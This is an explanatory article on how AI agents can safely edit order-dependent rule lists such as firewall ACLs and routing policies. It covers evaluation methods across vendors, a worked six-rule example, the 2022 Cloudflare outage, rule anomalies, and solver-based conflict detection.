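# How AI agents should edit rule systems in which order decides the outcome

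## What an order-dependent rule system is, and what can go wrong in an edit

An order-dependent rule system is a list of rules in which several rules can match the same case and their order decides which one applies. Firewalls, routing policies, mail filters and conditional formatting in spreadsheets all work this way. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks, now edit some of these lists when a user asks in plain language. An agent can write a rule that does what the user wanted and still cause harm by putting it in the wrong place.

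A rule has a condition, which describes the cases it applies to, and an action, which the system takes in those cases. In a firewall, the cases are packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. The condition usually names a sender, a receiver and a type of traffic, and the action is usually to permit or deny the packet. In an ordered rule list, position or a priority number decides which matching rule applies. The standard example in networking is the access control list, or ACL. *YANG Data Model for Network Access Control Lists (ACLs)* (Jethanandani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines an ACL as a user-ordered set of rules, so the administrator chooses the order.

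Under the same standard, a device carries out the actions of the first rule that matches a packet and does not process the rules after it, a method called first match. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) write it as a function M from inputs to rules. For a list S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ and an input r, M(r) = Sₖ, where k is the smallest number for which Sₖ matches r. Some systems use other methods, such as letting the last match win, but first match is common in firewalls.

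The function needs an answer for every input, so a default rule covers inputs that no ordinary rule matches. In many ACLs the default is an unwritten "deny" at the end of the list, which Mondal and colleagues model as a final rule. Other products display the default. Cisco's *Edit the Order of the Rules in Your Access Policy* describes two default access rules at the bottom of the policy page, one for internet traffic and one for private traffic.

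### Six rules, read from the top

Suppose a company's office machines have addresses in 10.1.0.0/16 and its application servers in 10.9.1.0/24. The firewall between them has six rules and applies the first one that matches.

| Rule | Action | From | To | Traffic | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deny | 10.1.5.0/24 | any | TCP port 22 | stops remote logins from a quarantined subnet |
| 2 | permit | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.9.1.0/24 | TCP port 443 | gives the office encrypted web access to the application servers |
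| 3 | deny | any | 10.9.1.10 | all ports | protects the payroll host |
| 4 | deny | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.9.1.10 | TCP port 8080 | none now; a leftover |
| 5 | permit | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.9.2.0/24 | all TCP | opens a second server network to the office |
| 6 | deny | any | any | everything | default rule |

Network engineers write a 32-bit address as four numbers from 0 to 255, each representing eight bits. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. Addresses in 10.1.5.0/24 share their first 24 bits, which are the first three numbers, so the block holds 256 addresses, from 10.1.5.0 to 10.1.5.255. A /16 block shares only the first two numbers and holds 65,536 addresses. The quarantined subnet therefore lies inside the office network. An address without a slash is a single machine, and the payroll host, 10.9.1.10, is one of the application servers. TCP is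 the protocol that carries most web and login traffic. The port number identifies the service a packet is for on the receiving machine. Port 22 is normally remote login, 443 is encrypted web traffic, and 8080 is a common choice for web applications.

The office machine 10.1.7.20 sends a packet to the payroll host on TCP port 443. Rule 1 does not match, because the sender is outside the quarantined subnet and the port is not 22. Rule 2 matches on sender, receiver and port, so the firewall permits the packet and never checks rule 3. The whole office can therefore reach the payroll host on port 443, even though someone who read only rule 3 would conclude that the host was closed to everybody.

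If the same machine tries port 8080 instead, rule 2 doesn't match and rule 3 denies the packet. Rule 4 would deny it too, but rule 4 never decides the outcome for any packet, because rule 3 comes before it and matches everything rule 4 matches.

Two rules overlap when at least one case matches both. If their actions also differ, the overlap is a conflict (Mondal and colleagues call it a "conflicting overlap"), and the order of the rules can change an outcome. Rules 2 and 3 conflict, so moving rule 3 above rule 2 would make the office lose access to port 443 on the payroll host. Rules 3 and 4 overlap without conflict because both deny, so an administrator could swap them without affecting any packet. Rules 2 and 5 do not overlap, because no address belongs to both server networks.

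### A correct rule with no stated place

A user now asks an agent to "let the office reach the application servers". The agent writes rule N: permit 10.1.0.0/16 to 10.9.1.0/24, all TCP. N correctly expresses the request, because its sender block is the office, its receiver block is the application servers, and its action is to permit.

The agent still has to choose where to put N. If N goes below rule 6, it would do nothing and fail the request, because rule 6 matches every packet that reaches it. If N goes directly above rule 6, it opens every TCP port on the application servers to the office, except where an earlier rule denies the packet. The payroll host stays closed apart from port 443, and the quarantined subnet still cannot open remote logins. If N goes above rule 1, it applies before any of the denials, so the office can reach the payroll host on every TCP port and quarantined machines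 can log in to the application servers.

Both placements that work fit the user's words, since its address makes the payroll host an application server and the quarantined subnet is part of the office. The user may have meant to include them, but probably wasn't thinking about either and may not know that rules 1 and 3 exist.

Mondal and colleagues argue more generally that the intent behind a change is often simple and unambiguous on its own, and that the trouble comes from how the change interacts with existing rules. When they had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, write new blocks of routing policy for a small synthetic network, it wrote each block correctly on the first attempt. But several positions in the order were equally valid, and the instruction didn't specify which to use. A stronger model may do better if a comment or an old ticket records why rule 3 is there, but it will still have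 this difficulty if only the user knows the missing fact.

### How agents come to edit rule lists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a computer interface, to pursue goals that users often state in natural language. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) calls a network operations system "agentic" if it keeps track of its state across steps, selects tools and carries out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some steps. The paper separates the authority to propose a change from the authority to apply it, so a system may draft a new configuration without having permission to install it.

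Requests to such systems look much like the one behind rule N. *Build AI-assisted firewall workflows with Ansible Automation Platform* (Zdyb, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, opens with the question "Can you allow app-client-01 to reach the database on port 5432?" and follows it from a service ticket to a firewall change, with human approvals along the way. The question includes everything a condition needs (a sender, a receiver and a port) but no information about the rules already on the firewall.

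Cisco, a maker of network equipment, documents two assistants that create firewall rules from such requests. The first is Policy Copilot. According to Cisco's *How Policy Copilot works*, the user describes the access wanted, reviews one or more recommended options and any warnings about overlaps and policy conflicts, and approves the preferred option before it is deployed. Cisco's *Example prompts and expected outcomes* adds that the copilot recommends where to put a new rule. Neither page explains how the copilot chooses that position, so a user cannot tell from them whether it would put N above or below the payroll block.

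The second is the AI Assistant. Cisco's *Automate policy rule creation* shows it handling a request to let Rick Miles use Facebook on a work computer only from the office. The assistant asks whether "Facebook" means an application, a web address or a zone, which policy should hold the rule, what to name it, and which user and category it belongs to. Then it shows a summary and asks for confirmation. The category narrows where the rule can go, because Cisco's firewalls number rules in one sequence across all categories, as Cisco's *Access control rule order* explains. But the assistant never asks in this dialogue which existing rule the new one should override.

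Alibaba Cloud's *Configure access control policies using Security Operations Agent* describes an agent that proposes rules from seven days of traffic logs rather than from a request. No proposed rule takes effect until the user applies it. By default every proposed rule has the priority "Highest", and the agent never proposes a denial. A user who accepts a proposed permit rule unchanged therefore puts it ahead of all existing denials, which in the six-rule list means above rule 1. Rules based on observed traffic are probably narrower than N, and the user can change the priority first. But the default sets the rule's precedence before anyone has considered it, even though Alibaba Cloud recommends the feature partly as a protection against incorrect priorities.

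Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, has an assistant that changes security rules and other settings. The assistant shows each planned change and waits for the user's explicit approval, according to Cloudflare's *Agent Lee*. It has been able to make changes since April 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Agent Lee adds Write Operations and Generative UI* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks plans to relax such approvals in stages. Its *Scale Network Security beyond Human Limits* (2026) announces a Configuration Agent that generates, validates and coordinates policy changes. Customers start by approving every plan and can later let agents do well-understood work alone, but sensitive configuration changes still need approval.

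Approval helps only with errors the approver can see. A plain-language summary of rule N reads almost exactly like the request whether N goes above rule 1 or above rule 6, so an approver who reads only the summary may not notice that N is in the wrong place.

### The Cloudflare outage of 21 June 2022

Experienced engineers also miss errors of order. On 21 June 2022, a change to Cloudflare's routing policy took 19 of its data centres offline. It was a human and tooling error that involved no AI agent. Strickx and Hartman (2022) published the company's account, *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022*, the same day.

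The policy controls which addresses Cloudflare's routers announce over BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Routers announce addresses in blocks called prefixes, written in the slash notation above. The policy is an ordered list of terms, each with a condition and an action, and the router works through them in sequence to decide whether to announce a prefix. If a policy change makes the router withdraw a prefix, other networks can no longer reach those addresses by that route.

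Cloudflare was standardising the informational labels, called BGP communities, that it attaches to some prefixes, or blocks of addresses. The change added labels to the site-local prefixes, which Cloudflare's servers use to communicate with each other and connect to customers' own servers. On most routers, it added only a few lines and was harmless.

The 19 data centres had a newer design with an extra layer of routers, called spines, and there the change also reordered the policy. The two terms that advertised the site-local prefixes moved from the top of the list to the bottom, below a term named REJECT-THE-REST, which rejects everything that reaches it. Both terms were still correct and had their new labels, but they no longer had any effect, just as rule N would have none below rule 6. The spines immediately withdrew the site-local prefixes.

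Cloudflare's servers in those locations could then no longer reach the customers' servers. An internal load balancer, which spreads requests among groups of machines, also stopped working, so small groups received as much traffic as the largest ones and became overloaded. The engineers had lost direct access to the sites and had to use backup procedures to get in. The 19 locations made up 4% of Cloudflare's network but included many of its busiest, such as London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Tokyo, and the outage affected half of all requests.

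The outage began at 06:27 UTC. Cloudflare declared an incident five minutes later and had found the cause by 06:58, when the first data centre came back online. The last repair was in place at 07:42. It took that long partly because engineers undid one another's repairs, so the fault kept returning.

The change had gone through a dry run, a review by several engineers and a staged rollout. The reviewers had a diff, a listing of the differences between the old and the new configuration. It marked the moved terms with exclamation marks and printed them in their new order, but did not show where each had stood before. Strickx and Hartman concede that at first glance the change on the spines might look identical to the harmless one on the other routers. The rollout started at 03:56 in a location with the older design, where the change was harmless, and reached data centres with spines only in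 the final step. The two and a half hours of successful deployment before that step had therefore not tested the reordering on the spines.

Cloudflare knew about this error within minutes because it removed access. An error that grants access is harder to notice because nobody complains about it. Cisco warns in its page on rule order that a badly arranged list can let through traffic that the firewall should block. With N above rule 1, every application the office wanted would work, and the payroll host could stay open until an audit or an intruder found it.

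Cloudflare planned to redesign the policy so that nobody could put its terms in the wrong order by accident. It also planned to bring the newer data centres into the rollout earlier and to have routers reverse a change automatically unless an engineer confirmed it. The last two measures would have made the outage smaller and shorter, but the site-local terms would still have ended up below the reject.

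## Finding out which rule wins in the system being edited

An agent has to know how the system decides which rule wins before it can choose a position for a rule. Some products give precedence to rules near the top of a list, and others to rules near the bottom. Network products mostly use first match, last match, numbered priorities or most specific match, and some combine them.

### First match and last match

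Cisco routers apply the first rule in an access list that matches a packet, and each list ends with an unwritten rule that denies everything else, according to Cisco's 2007 guide *IP Access List Entry Sequence Numbering*.

According to the manual page for *pf.conf*, its configuration file, OpenBSD's packet filter pf goes through the rules from first to last, and the last matching "block" or "pass" rule decides. An administrator who wants to block everything except a few services therefore writes "block all" on the first line and the exceptions below it. On a Cisco router, where the first matching rule decides, a "deny everything" entry in first place would stop all traffic.

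The keyword "quick" exempts a pf rule from last match. When a quick rule matches, pf applies it and ignores the rules below it. Zaliva (2009), in *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies*, writes the same small policy in last-match and first-match styles. In the last-match version, the first rule blocks all incoming traffic and the last rule allows traffic to port 22. The first-match version adds "quick" to both rules and reverses their order. Many real files mix the styles. In these files, a quick rule loses only to a matching quick rule above it, while a plain rule also loses to any matching block or pass rule below it.

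### Numbered priorities

Cloud networks often order rules by a priority number, not by their position on the screen or in a file. In both Azure and Google Cloud, a lower number means a higher priority, but the two handle ties differently. Azure filters virtual network traffic with lists of rules called network security groups. Users can give their rules priorities from 100 to 4096, and a group can't contain two rules with the same priority and direction.

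Google Cloud lets Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) firewall rules share a priority, which can be any number from 0 to 65535. If a permit and a deny have the same priority, the deny wins. If the tied rules have the same action, the tie doesn't affect the outcome, but either one may appear in the log. Rules in Google Cloud's firewall policies, a separate feature, cannot tie because each has a unique priority number.

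Google's tie-break in favor of denial applies only between rules of equal priority. In Google's example, one rule denies all incoming traffic at priority 1000 and another permits traffic to the web servers on port 80. The permit has no effect at 1000 or any higher number, but at 999 it opens the port. Narrower rules get no preference, so a permit for all ports overrides a denial of port 22 if the permit has the higher priority.

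In some products, a rule's action takes precedence over its priority number. AWS Network Firewall, which uses the Suricata rule engine, offers two evaluation orders. In "strict order", it evaluates rule groups by priority and the rules within each group in the order listed. In "action order", it evaluates every pass rule before any drop rule, whatever their priorities. An agent then cannot use a drop rule to make an exception to a pass rule, wherever it puts that rule. AWS recommends strict order, but action order is the default.

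### Most specific match

Each entry in a router's route table gives a target for a block of destination addresses. When several entries match a packet, the router uses the one with the longest prefix, meaning the smallest block, whatever order the entries appear in. In an example from AWS's *How route priority works*, one route sends 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every address, to the internet, and another sends 172.31.0.0/16 to a neighbouring private network. A packet for 172.31.4.4 matches both and goes to the private network.

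This method works well for a single address field because two blocks that contain the same address are either identical or nested, so only identical blocks can tie. In a tie, AWS prefers a static route, such as one to an internet gateway, to a route learned automatically from a VPN connection.

Some ties have no predictable winner. AWS lets a route refer to a prefix list, a named collection of address blocks. If two routes refer to overlapping lists but have different targets, AWS picks one at random and keeps using it. *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers* (Baker, 1995), the general standard for routers, lets a router left with several routes discard all but one arbitrarily or share the traffic among them, according to the copy in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia.

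### One packet, different answers

Rules 2 and 3 of the six-rule example both match the packet from the office machine 10.1.7.20 to the payroll host 10.9.1.10 on TCP port 443. Rule 6 matches every packet and would always win under last match, so for this comparison it is the default and applies only if no other rule matches.

First match permits the packet by rule 2. Last match denies it by rule 3.

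Choosing the most specific match doesn't settle whether rule 2 or rule 3 wins. Rule 2 is narrower in sender and port, because it matches only the office and port 443, while rule 3 matches any sender and any port. But rule 3 is narrower in receiver, because it matches one machine, while rule 2 matches 256 addresses. Each rule matches packets that the other does not, so neither is a special case of the other. A router avoids this problem by comparing only destinations.

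A common rule of thumb has the same problem. Cisco advises administrators to put more specific references to a network before more general ones. This settles the order of a rule for one machine and a rule for its whole subnet, but not the order of rules 2 and 3. If a user tells an agent that "the more specific rule should win", that instruction doesn't settle what to do with the payroll host.

### Matches that do not end the evaluation

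A rule can match a packet without deciding its outcome. A "match" rule in pf sets options, such as the queue a packet waits in, but does not block or pass it, and evaluation continues. A "log" option takes effect every time its rule matches, so one packet can be logged more than once.

Moving such a rule can still change outcomes. If a match rule translates a packet's address, pf checks later rules against the new address, so a rule for the old one no longer applies. A pf rule can also attach a tag to a packet. The tag stays even if another rule decides the outcome, and later rules can test for it.

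Other products have rules that send evaluation elsewhere. Netfilter, the standard Linux firewall, groups rules into lists called chains. As Zaliva describes it, a JUMP rule sends the packet to the top of another chain. If that chain reaches no decision, the packet comes back to the rule after the JUMP. A GOTO rule also sends the packet to another chain, but the packet then returns to the chain that made the last JUMP, not the chain it just left. IPFW, a FreeBSD firewall, has a SKIPTO action that makes a packet skip all rules below a given number. IPFW would never check that packet against a new rule in the skipped range, even if the new rule stood above every rule it was meant to override.

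Route maps, the ordered lists that Cisco routers use for routing policy, can contain "goto", "continue" and "call" statements that link one block to other route maps. Because of these statements, Mondal and colleagues ignored the actions when they counted overlaps between blocks, and they describe their count as an upper bound. An agent that finds one of these statements has to follow the path a case takes through the lists instead of reading one list from top to bottom.

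### Several policies in sequence

A packet often passes through more than one list of rules. Google Cloud's *Evaluation order for firewall policies and rules* gives this order: the organisation's policy, the policies of any folders that contain the project (from the top down), Google's regional system policies, the VPC rules, the global network policies, the regional network policies, and finally a built-in action. A permit or a deny at any stage ends the evaluation. The packet moves to the next stage if it matches a rule with the action "goto_next" or if no rule in the policy matches.

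Rule N could have priority 0, the highest, among the VPC rules and still have no effect, because an organisation policy had already denied the packets. One network setting causes the VPC rules to be evaluated after the network policies. An administrator who changes this setting can reverse the outcome for some packets without editing any rule.

Azure Firewall, a separate product from Azure's network security groups, sorts rules by type first. According to Microsoft, address-translation rules run first, then network rules, then application rules. Within each type, rules inherited from a parent policy run before the policy's own. In Microsoft's example, a child policy's network collection with priority 1300 runs after the parent's network collection with priority 1500, because the parent goes first, but before the parent's application collection with priority 1000, because network rules go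 first. Sorting the collections by priority number alone would get both comparisons wrong.

Layers can also work in series, so that each one can block what another allows. An administrator can attach one Azure network security group to a subnet and another to a machine's network interface. Microsoft's *Determine network security group effective rules* states that each level then needs a rule that allows the traffic. If an agent adds a correct allow rule at one level, the other level may still block the traffic, and moving the new rule higher in its list would not help.

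Other software may write to the list too. GKE on Azure, Google's system for running application clusters on Microsoft's cloud, adds and changes its own rules at priorities of 500 and above. Google Cloud's *Network security groups* tells users to keep their own rules between 100 and 499. A user rule at 600 might work until the software adds a rule that takes precedence over it.

### Defaults and rules with no stated position

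Products also differ in what happens when no rule matches. A Cisco access list denies the packet and pf passes it. Google Cloud denies incoming traffic to a virtual machine and allows outgoing traffic. Azure adds low-priority rules that users can override but not remove. One, at priority 65000, permits incoming traffic from the same virtual network, and another, at 65500, denies all other incoming traffic. If an agent deletes a rule that blocks traffic between two servers in the same Azure network, the rule at 65000 may then allow that traffic. On a Cisco router, the default denial could still block it after the same deletion.

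Cisco's unwritten deny does not apply when an interface's access list is empty or does not exist, so the interface permits all traffic. Once someone enters the first statement, the deny takes effect and can block everything else, possibly including the administrator's own connection. Deleting a statement can have the opposite effect. Cisco's guide to access lists shows that trying to delete one line of a numbered list with the older command form deletes the whole list. An interface that still refers to the list should then permit all traffic.

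Many interfaces accept a new rule without a position and assign one automatically. Cisco's routers put an entry with no sequence number at the end of the list and number it 10 higher than the last entry. Suppose the six rules are numbered 10 to 60, with "deny everything" at 60, and an agent enters rule N without a number. N becomes entry 70, which no packet reaches because entry 60 denies everything first. The entry is still valid, so an agent that checks only whether the router accepted the command would report success. If the list had relied on the unwritten deny instead of rule 6, the same command would have worked, because the unwritten deny always stays below the last entry.

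In pf, by contrast, appending N would override all the earlier rules if none of them were `quick`, and would open the payroll host to the office on every TCP port. Google Cloud gives a VPC firewall rule priority 1000 if none is stated, so N would lose to any matching deny rule with a priority number of 1000 or lower.

Even an explicit number does not always fix an entry's position. In a standard access list, the Cisco type that filters only by sender, the router orders entries by address. Cisco's guide shows a new entry numbered 18 above entry 15, because entry 18 matches a single machine and entry 15 matches a network.

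### Habits from another product

A language model trained on many first-match configurations may also put an exception above the general rule in pf, where the general rule would then override the exception. This risk is easy to infer from the manuals, but no one seems to have published measurements of how often models make this mistake.

The closest work is Taghiyev and Aslanbayli's *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025), which describes a prototype that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules. They note that companies often run Palo Alto, Fortinet and Cisco firewalls side by side, and that correctness depends on details such as rule order and system defaults. They argue that a general model should not write device commands directly, so in their design the model fills in a vendor-neutral form and a conventional program translates it. The prototype passed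 about 85% of its hand-written tests, but it produced commands only for Palo Alto, so the tests did not measure how often errors occur when moving between vendors.

In their design, the model doesn't write the vendor's syntax, but something still has to choose the order of the rules. In their worked example, the translating program inserts a denial before a permit. The order probably makes no difference there, because one rule concerns the finance department and the other concerns guests. With rules 2 and 3, putting the denial first would close port 443 on the payroll host.

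Knowing the vendor or the operating system is not enough to prevent such errors. Zaliva lists two firewalls that run on FreeBSD, IPFW, which uses first match, and IPFilter, which uses last match. Even pf differs between systems. In CheriBSD, which is derived from FreeBSD, pf has separate translation rules that by default must come before the filter rules, while in OpenBSD's version translation is an option of ordinary rules.

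### Establishing the precedence in force

An agent should first identify the product, its version and any setting that changes the evaluation order, such as strict order in AWS Network Firewall. It can then read the official documentation for that version instead of relying on memory.

Next it should read the running configuration. A file on disk may contain edits that nobody has loaded. Even an unedited pf file can differ from the rules in force, because pf looks up host names when it loads the rules and may still be using an old address. On a Cisco router, an access list has no effect until a command applies it, for instance to an interface. According to Cisco's 2007 guide, the router also does not save sequence numbers and returns to the default numbering after a restart, so a number chosen from an old printout may now fall between different rules. Google Cloud's "effective firewall rules"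 view collects the rules from all the policies that apply to one machine's network interface.

The agent can then test its reading with packets that the candidate methods treat differently. In the six-rule list, two packets are enough to tell four methods apart. One is the payroll packet, which matches rules 2 and 3. The other is a remote login from the quarantined machine 10.1.5.9 to 10.9.2.15, in the second server network. Rule 1 denies this login and rule 5 permits it.

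| Method | Payroll packet, port 443 | Quarantined login, port 22 |
|---|---|---|
| First match | permit | deny |
| Last match | deny | permit |
| Equal priorities, deny wins | deny | deny |
| All permits before all denials | permit | permit |

Testing a packet from the office to the payroll host on port 8080 would not show whether the first or last matching rule wins, because the two rules that match it, 3 and 4, both deny it. Checking the rule counters can still show which method applies, because the packet adds to rule 3's count under first match and to rule 4's under last match. Cisco's "show ip access-lists" command displays a count for each entry, and pf keeps statistics for rules that have labels.

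Each test needs a new connection. By default, pf passes the packets of an existing connection without evaluating any rules, and Azure and Google Cloud apply a changed rule only to new connections. Google Cloud keeps tracking an allowed connection as long as it carries at least one packet every ten minutes. An agent that tests over an old connection may see the outcome of rules that no longer exist. A failed connection is weak evidence on its own, because another layer may have blocked it or the server may be down. The agent should check a counter or log to confirm which rule matched.

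Google suggests temporarily disabling a rule, with logging on, to find out whether it decides a given case. Disabling a deny rule on a live system would expose whatever the rule protects, and a test login from a quarantined machine may set off an alarm. An agent should run such tests on a copy of the system unless the user has agreed to run them on the live one. An analysis program such as Batfish, which Mondal and colleagues use to compare policies, can compute outcomes without sending traffic. But it relies on its own model of the product, so its result is weaker evidence of how the device behaves than the result of sending a real packet.

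Finally, the agent should write down what it found so that the user or another agent can check it. For the six-rule firewall, the note might read: "The firewall checks entries in ascending order of entry number and applies the first match. Entry 60 denies everything, so new entries need a number below 60. No other policy filters this traffic. I tested this with one packet that matches rules 2 and 3 and one that matches rules 1 and 5." The note should also include the product version and the date, because an upgrade or a changed setting can make it wrong.

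## Finding the existing rules that a new rule collides with

Once an agent knows how the system chooses between matching rules, it can look for existing rules that compete with the new one. A quick comparison flags rules 1, 3, 4 and 6 as conflicting with rule N, because each denies packets that N permits. But rule 4 is a false alarm, and overriding rule 6 is what the user asked for. Existing programs can quickly do the set arithmetic needed to separate these from the conflicts that matter.

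### Four relations between two rules

Firewall researchers call a suspicious relation between two rules an anomaly. The usual classification comes from Ehab Al-Shaer and Hazem Hamed. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) sets it out for first-match lists. In the table, rule i is above rule j, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the sets of packets that each rule matches on its own.

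| Anomaly | Condition | Actions | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Pⱼ ⊆ Pᵢ: the earlier rule matches everything the later one does | different | rule 6 above rule N |
| Generalization | Pᵢ ⊂ Pⱼ: the later rule matches everything the earlier one does, and more | different | rule 2 above rule 6 |
| Correlation | Pᵢ and Pⱼ share packets, but each also has packets of its own | different | rule 2 above rule 3 |
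| Redundancy | Pⱼ ⊆ Pᵢ; or Pᵢ ⊂ Pⱼ and no rule between them with the other action overlaps rule i | same | rule 3 above rule 4 |

Shadowing is probably an error, because the later rule never takes effect. *FIREMAN*, a paper by Yuan, Mai and colleagues on a program that checks firewall lists, gives an example. The first rule accepts all outgoing TCP traffic from a local network. The second blocks part of that network from the port that the MyDoom worm used as a back door. The second rule is correct on its own, but the first leaves the port open.

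Generalization is an ordinary way of writing an exception, with a narrow permit above a broad denial or a narrow denial above a broad permit. Correlation can be deliberate too, but it is harder to read, because you can't tell from either rule alone what should happen to packets that match both. Both papers therefore treat these two relations as warnings. Yuan and colleagues found 16 of these warnings in a 141-rule list from a company's firewall, and concluded that the list probably contained no mistake. The list's author had let all ICMP traffic (the protocol behind ping) through to four machines, blocked ping and traceroute to the rest of those machines' networks, and accepted all other ICMP traffic. An agent that changed the rules to clear every warning would have removed these exceptions.

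Al-Shaer and colleagues class redundancy as an error because the firewall wastes time checking the extra rule. But deleting a redundant rule can be dangerous if the list is about to change. Rule 3, which protects the payroll host, is redundant in the six-rule list because rule 6 would deny the same packets without it. The only permit between them, rule 5, does not cover the payroll host. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) describes algorithms that rewrite a list to remove all shadowing and redundancy. An agent that ran such an algorithm first could delete rule 3. If it then put N directly above rule 6, it would open ports on the payroll host that rule 3 would have kept closed.

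Something similar could happen on a real firewall. Yuan and colleagues' program flagged two rules denying private address blocks at the end of a list, where the default already denied everything, and the administrator agreed to remove them. If someone later appends a broad permit, the two denials won't be there to limit it. A redundant rule may be the only record that somebody wanted certain packets denied, so an agent should not delete one as a side effect of another request.

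People create anomalies even when they write a list from scratch. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given set of requirements, which took about 40 rules on average for a single firewall. Anomalies amounted to about 8% of the rules for experts, 13% for intermediate administrators and 27% for beginners.

Papers name the anomalies differently. *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies* (2008) calls a rule shadowed whenever earlier rules match all its packets, regardless of those rules' actions, so it would call rule 4 shadowed rather than redundant. An agent's report is clearer if it describes the relation between the rules, for example "rule 4 has no effect because rule 3 already denies all its traffic".

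### Comparing rules in pairs

The simplest way to find conflicts is to compare the new rule's condition with that of each existing rule, field by field. Two rules overlap only if they have values in common in every field. N and rule 1 share senders (the quarantined subnet), receivers (the application servers) and a port (22), so they overlap. N doesn't overlap with rule 5 because they share senders and ports but no receivers.

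The agent then compares each overlapping rule's action with N's. Rule 2 permits, as N does, so the conflicts are rules 1, 3, 4 and 6. The analysis program Batfish can do this kind of search with its findMatchingFilterLines query. According to Batfish's *Access-lists and firewall rules*, the query returns every line that matches any packet within a given set of conditions, and it can show only permits or only denials.

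Comparing rules in pairs can produce false alarms. N and rule 4 overlap and have different actions, but rule 3 already denies every packet that rule 4 matches. Overriding rule 4 therefore raises no questions beyond those raised by overriding rule 3.

Comparing rules one pair at a time can also miss errors. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one rule denies TCP traffic from 10.1.1.0/25 and another denies it from 10.1.1.128/25. A later rule permits TCP traffic from 10.1.1.0/24, which consists of exactly those two ranges. Compared with either denial alone, the permit looks like a general rule with an exception above it. But it never takes effect, because the two denials together cover all its packets.

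### Effective matches

Both problems disappear if the agent looks at what each rule really decides. The effective matches of rule k are the packets it matches minus those that rules 1 to k − 1 have already taken. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents*, call them "truly matched flows" and compute them from the top of the list. In the notation used above, T₁ = P₁, and for each later rule

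Tₖ = Pₖ − (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ₋₁).

The sets Tₖ never overlap, because each subtraction removes everything that earlier rules decide. Together they cover all packets, because the default rule decides whatever is left. Each packet that N matches is therefore in exactly one Tₖ, and intersecting N with each set shows which rule currently decides which of N's packets. An existing rule conflicts with N in practice only if its set shares packets with N and the two rules' actions differ.

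The next table does this for the six-rule list. It counts combinations of sender, receiver and port. N matches 2⁴⁰ of them, or about 1.1 trillion.

| Rule | Action | Packets that N and the rule both match | Those the rule decides now | Number decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deny | quarantined subnet to application servers, port 22 | all of them | 65,536 |
| 2 | permit | office to application servers, port 443 | all of them | 16.8 million |
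| 3 | deny | office to payroll host, all TCP ports | all except port 443, and port 22 from the quarantined subnet | 4.3 billion |
| 4 | deny | office to payroll host, port 8080 | none | 0 |
| 5 | permit | none | none | 0 |
| 6 | deny | everything N matches | whatever rules 1 to 3 leave | 1.1 trillion |

Rule 4 no longer needs attention. The conflict with rule 6 remains, but the user's request already settles it. The agent still has to deal with rules 1 and 3.

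An agent should not drop a conflict because it covers few packets, since the number of packets is a poor measure of how serious a conflict is. The conflict with rule 1 covers about 65,000 times fewer combinations than the one with rule 3, yet settling it the wrong way would let quarantined machines log in to the application servers.

Effective matches also depend on the current order. If someone deletes rule 3, rule 4 starts to apply to the traffic on port 8080 and now conflicts with N in practice. An agent that makes several edits should therefore recompute the effective matches after each one. In a pure last-match list, it should start at the bottom and subtract from each rule's matches those of the rules below it, instead of those above.

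### How programs compute these sets

There are too many possible packets to compute these sets by listing them. A sender address, a receiver address and a port take up 80 bits, which gives 2⁸⁰ combinations. *Checking Firewall Equivalence with Z3* (2018) estimates that a computer testing a billion packets a second would need 38 million years to compare two firewalls on all of them. The theorem prover Z3 can do the same comparison in a fraction of a second.

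One way around the problem is to represent a set of packets as a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions about single bits. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the block 128.0.0.0/8 contains all addresses whose first bit is 1 and whose next seven bits are 0, so eight questions describe almost 17 million addresses. 192.0.0.0/8 differs only in its second bit, which is 1. The diagram for the two blocks together omits the question about that bit, so it is smaller than the diagram for either block alone.

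Programs can combine, intersect and subtract such diagrams without going back to individual packets. If the bits always come in the same order, each set has only one possible diagram, so an empty result is easy to recognize. For rule 4, the program starts with the diagram for P₄ and subtracts those for rules 1, 2 and 3, which leaves the diagram for the empty set.

FIREMAN goes through a list once and tracks which packets have been accepted or denied so far. If earlier rules have already decided every packet that a rule matches, that rule has no effect. An agent can test a proposed position for N in the same way. FIREMAN checked an 800-rule list in under three seconds on the hardware of the time. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that decision diagrams also proved highly versatile as Batfish grew from a research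 prototype into an industrial product.

The other common method uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3. The solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To check rule 4, the agent asks the solver for a packet that matches N and rule 4 but not rules 1, 2 or 3. The solver tries values and works out what follows from them. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the cause so that it doesn't repeat the attempt. Here it proves that no such packet exists.

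The same question about rule 3 has an answer, such as a packet from 10.1.7.20 to 10.9.1.10 on port 8080. The agent can later show the user this packet as an example.

Microsoft has used this method on its Azure network. It says its engineers realised they could write access lists directly as logical formulas, and that their tool SecGuru replaced manual reviews of what an update would do. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) argues that relying on human effort or trial and error to keep such policies correct is impractical in very large data centres.

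An agent can run these checks in Batfish instead of building them itself. It can first use findMatchingFilterLines to list the denials that overlap N, then run searchFilters on each one to look for a packet that matches N's condition and is decided by that line. If the search finds nothing, the conflict is a false alarm. The filterLineReachability query finds lines that can never match a packet and lists the earlier lines that cover them, including lines that cover them only in combination.

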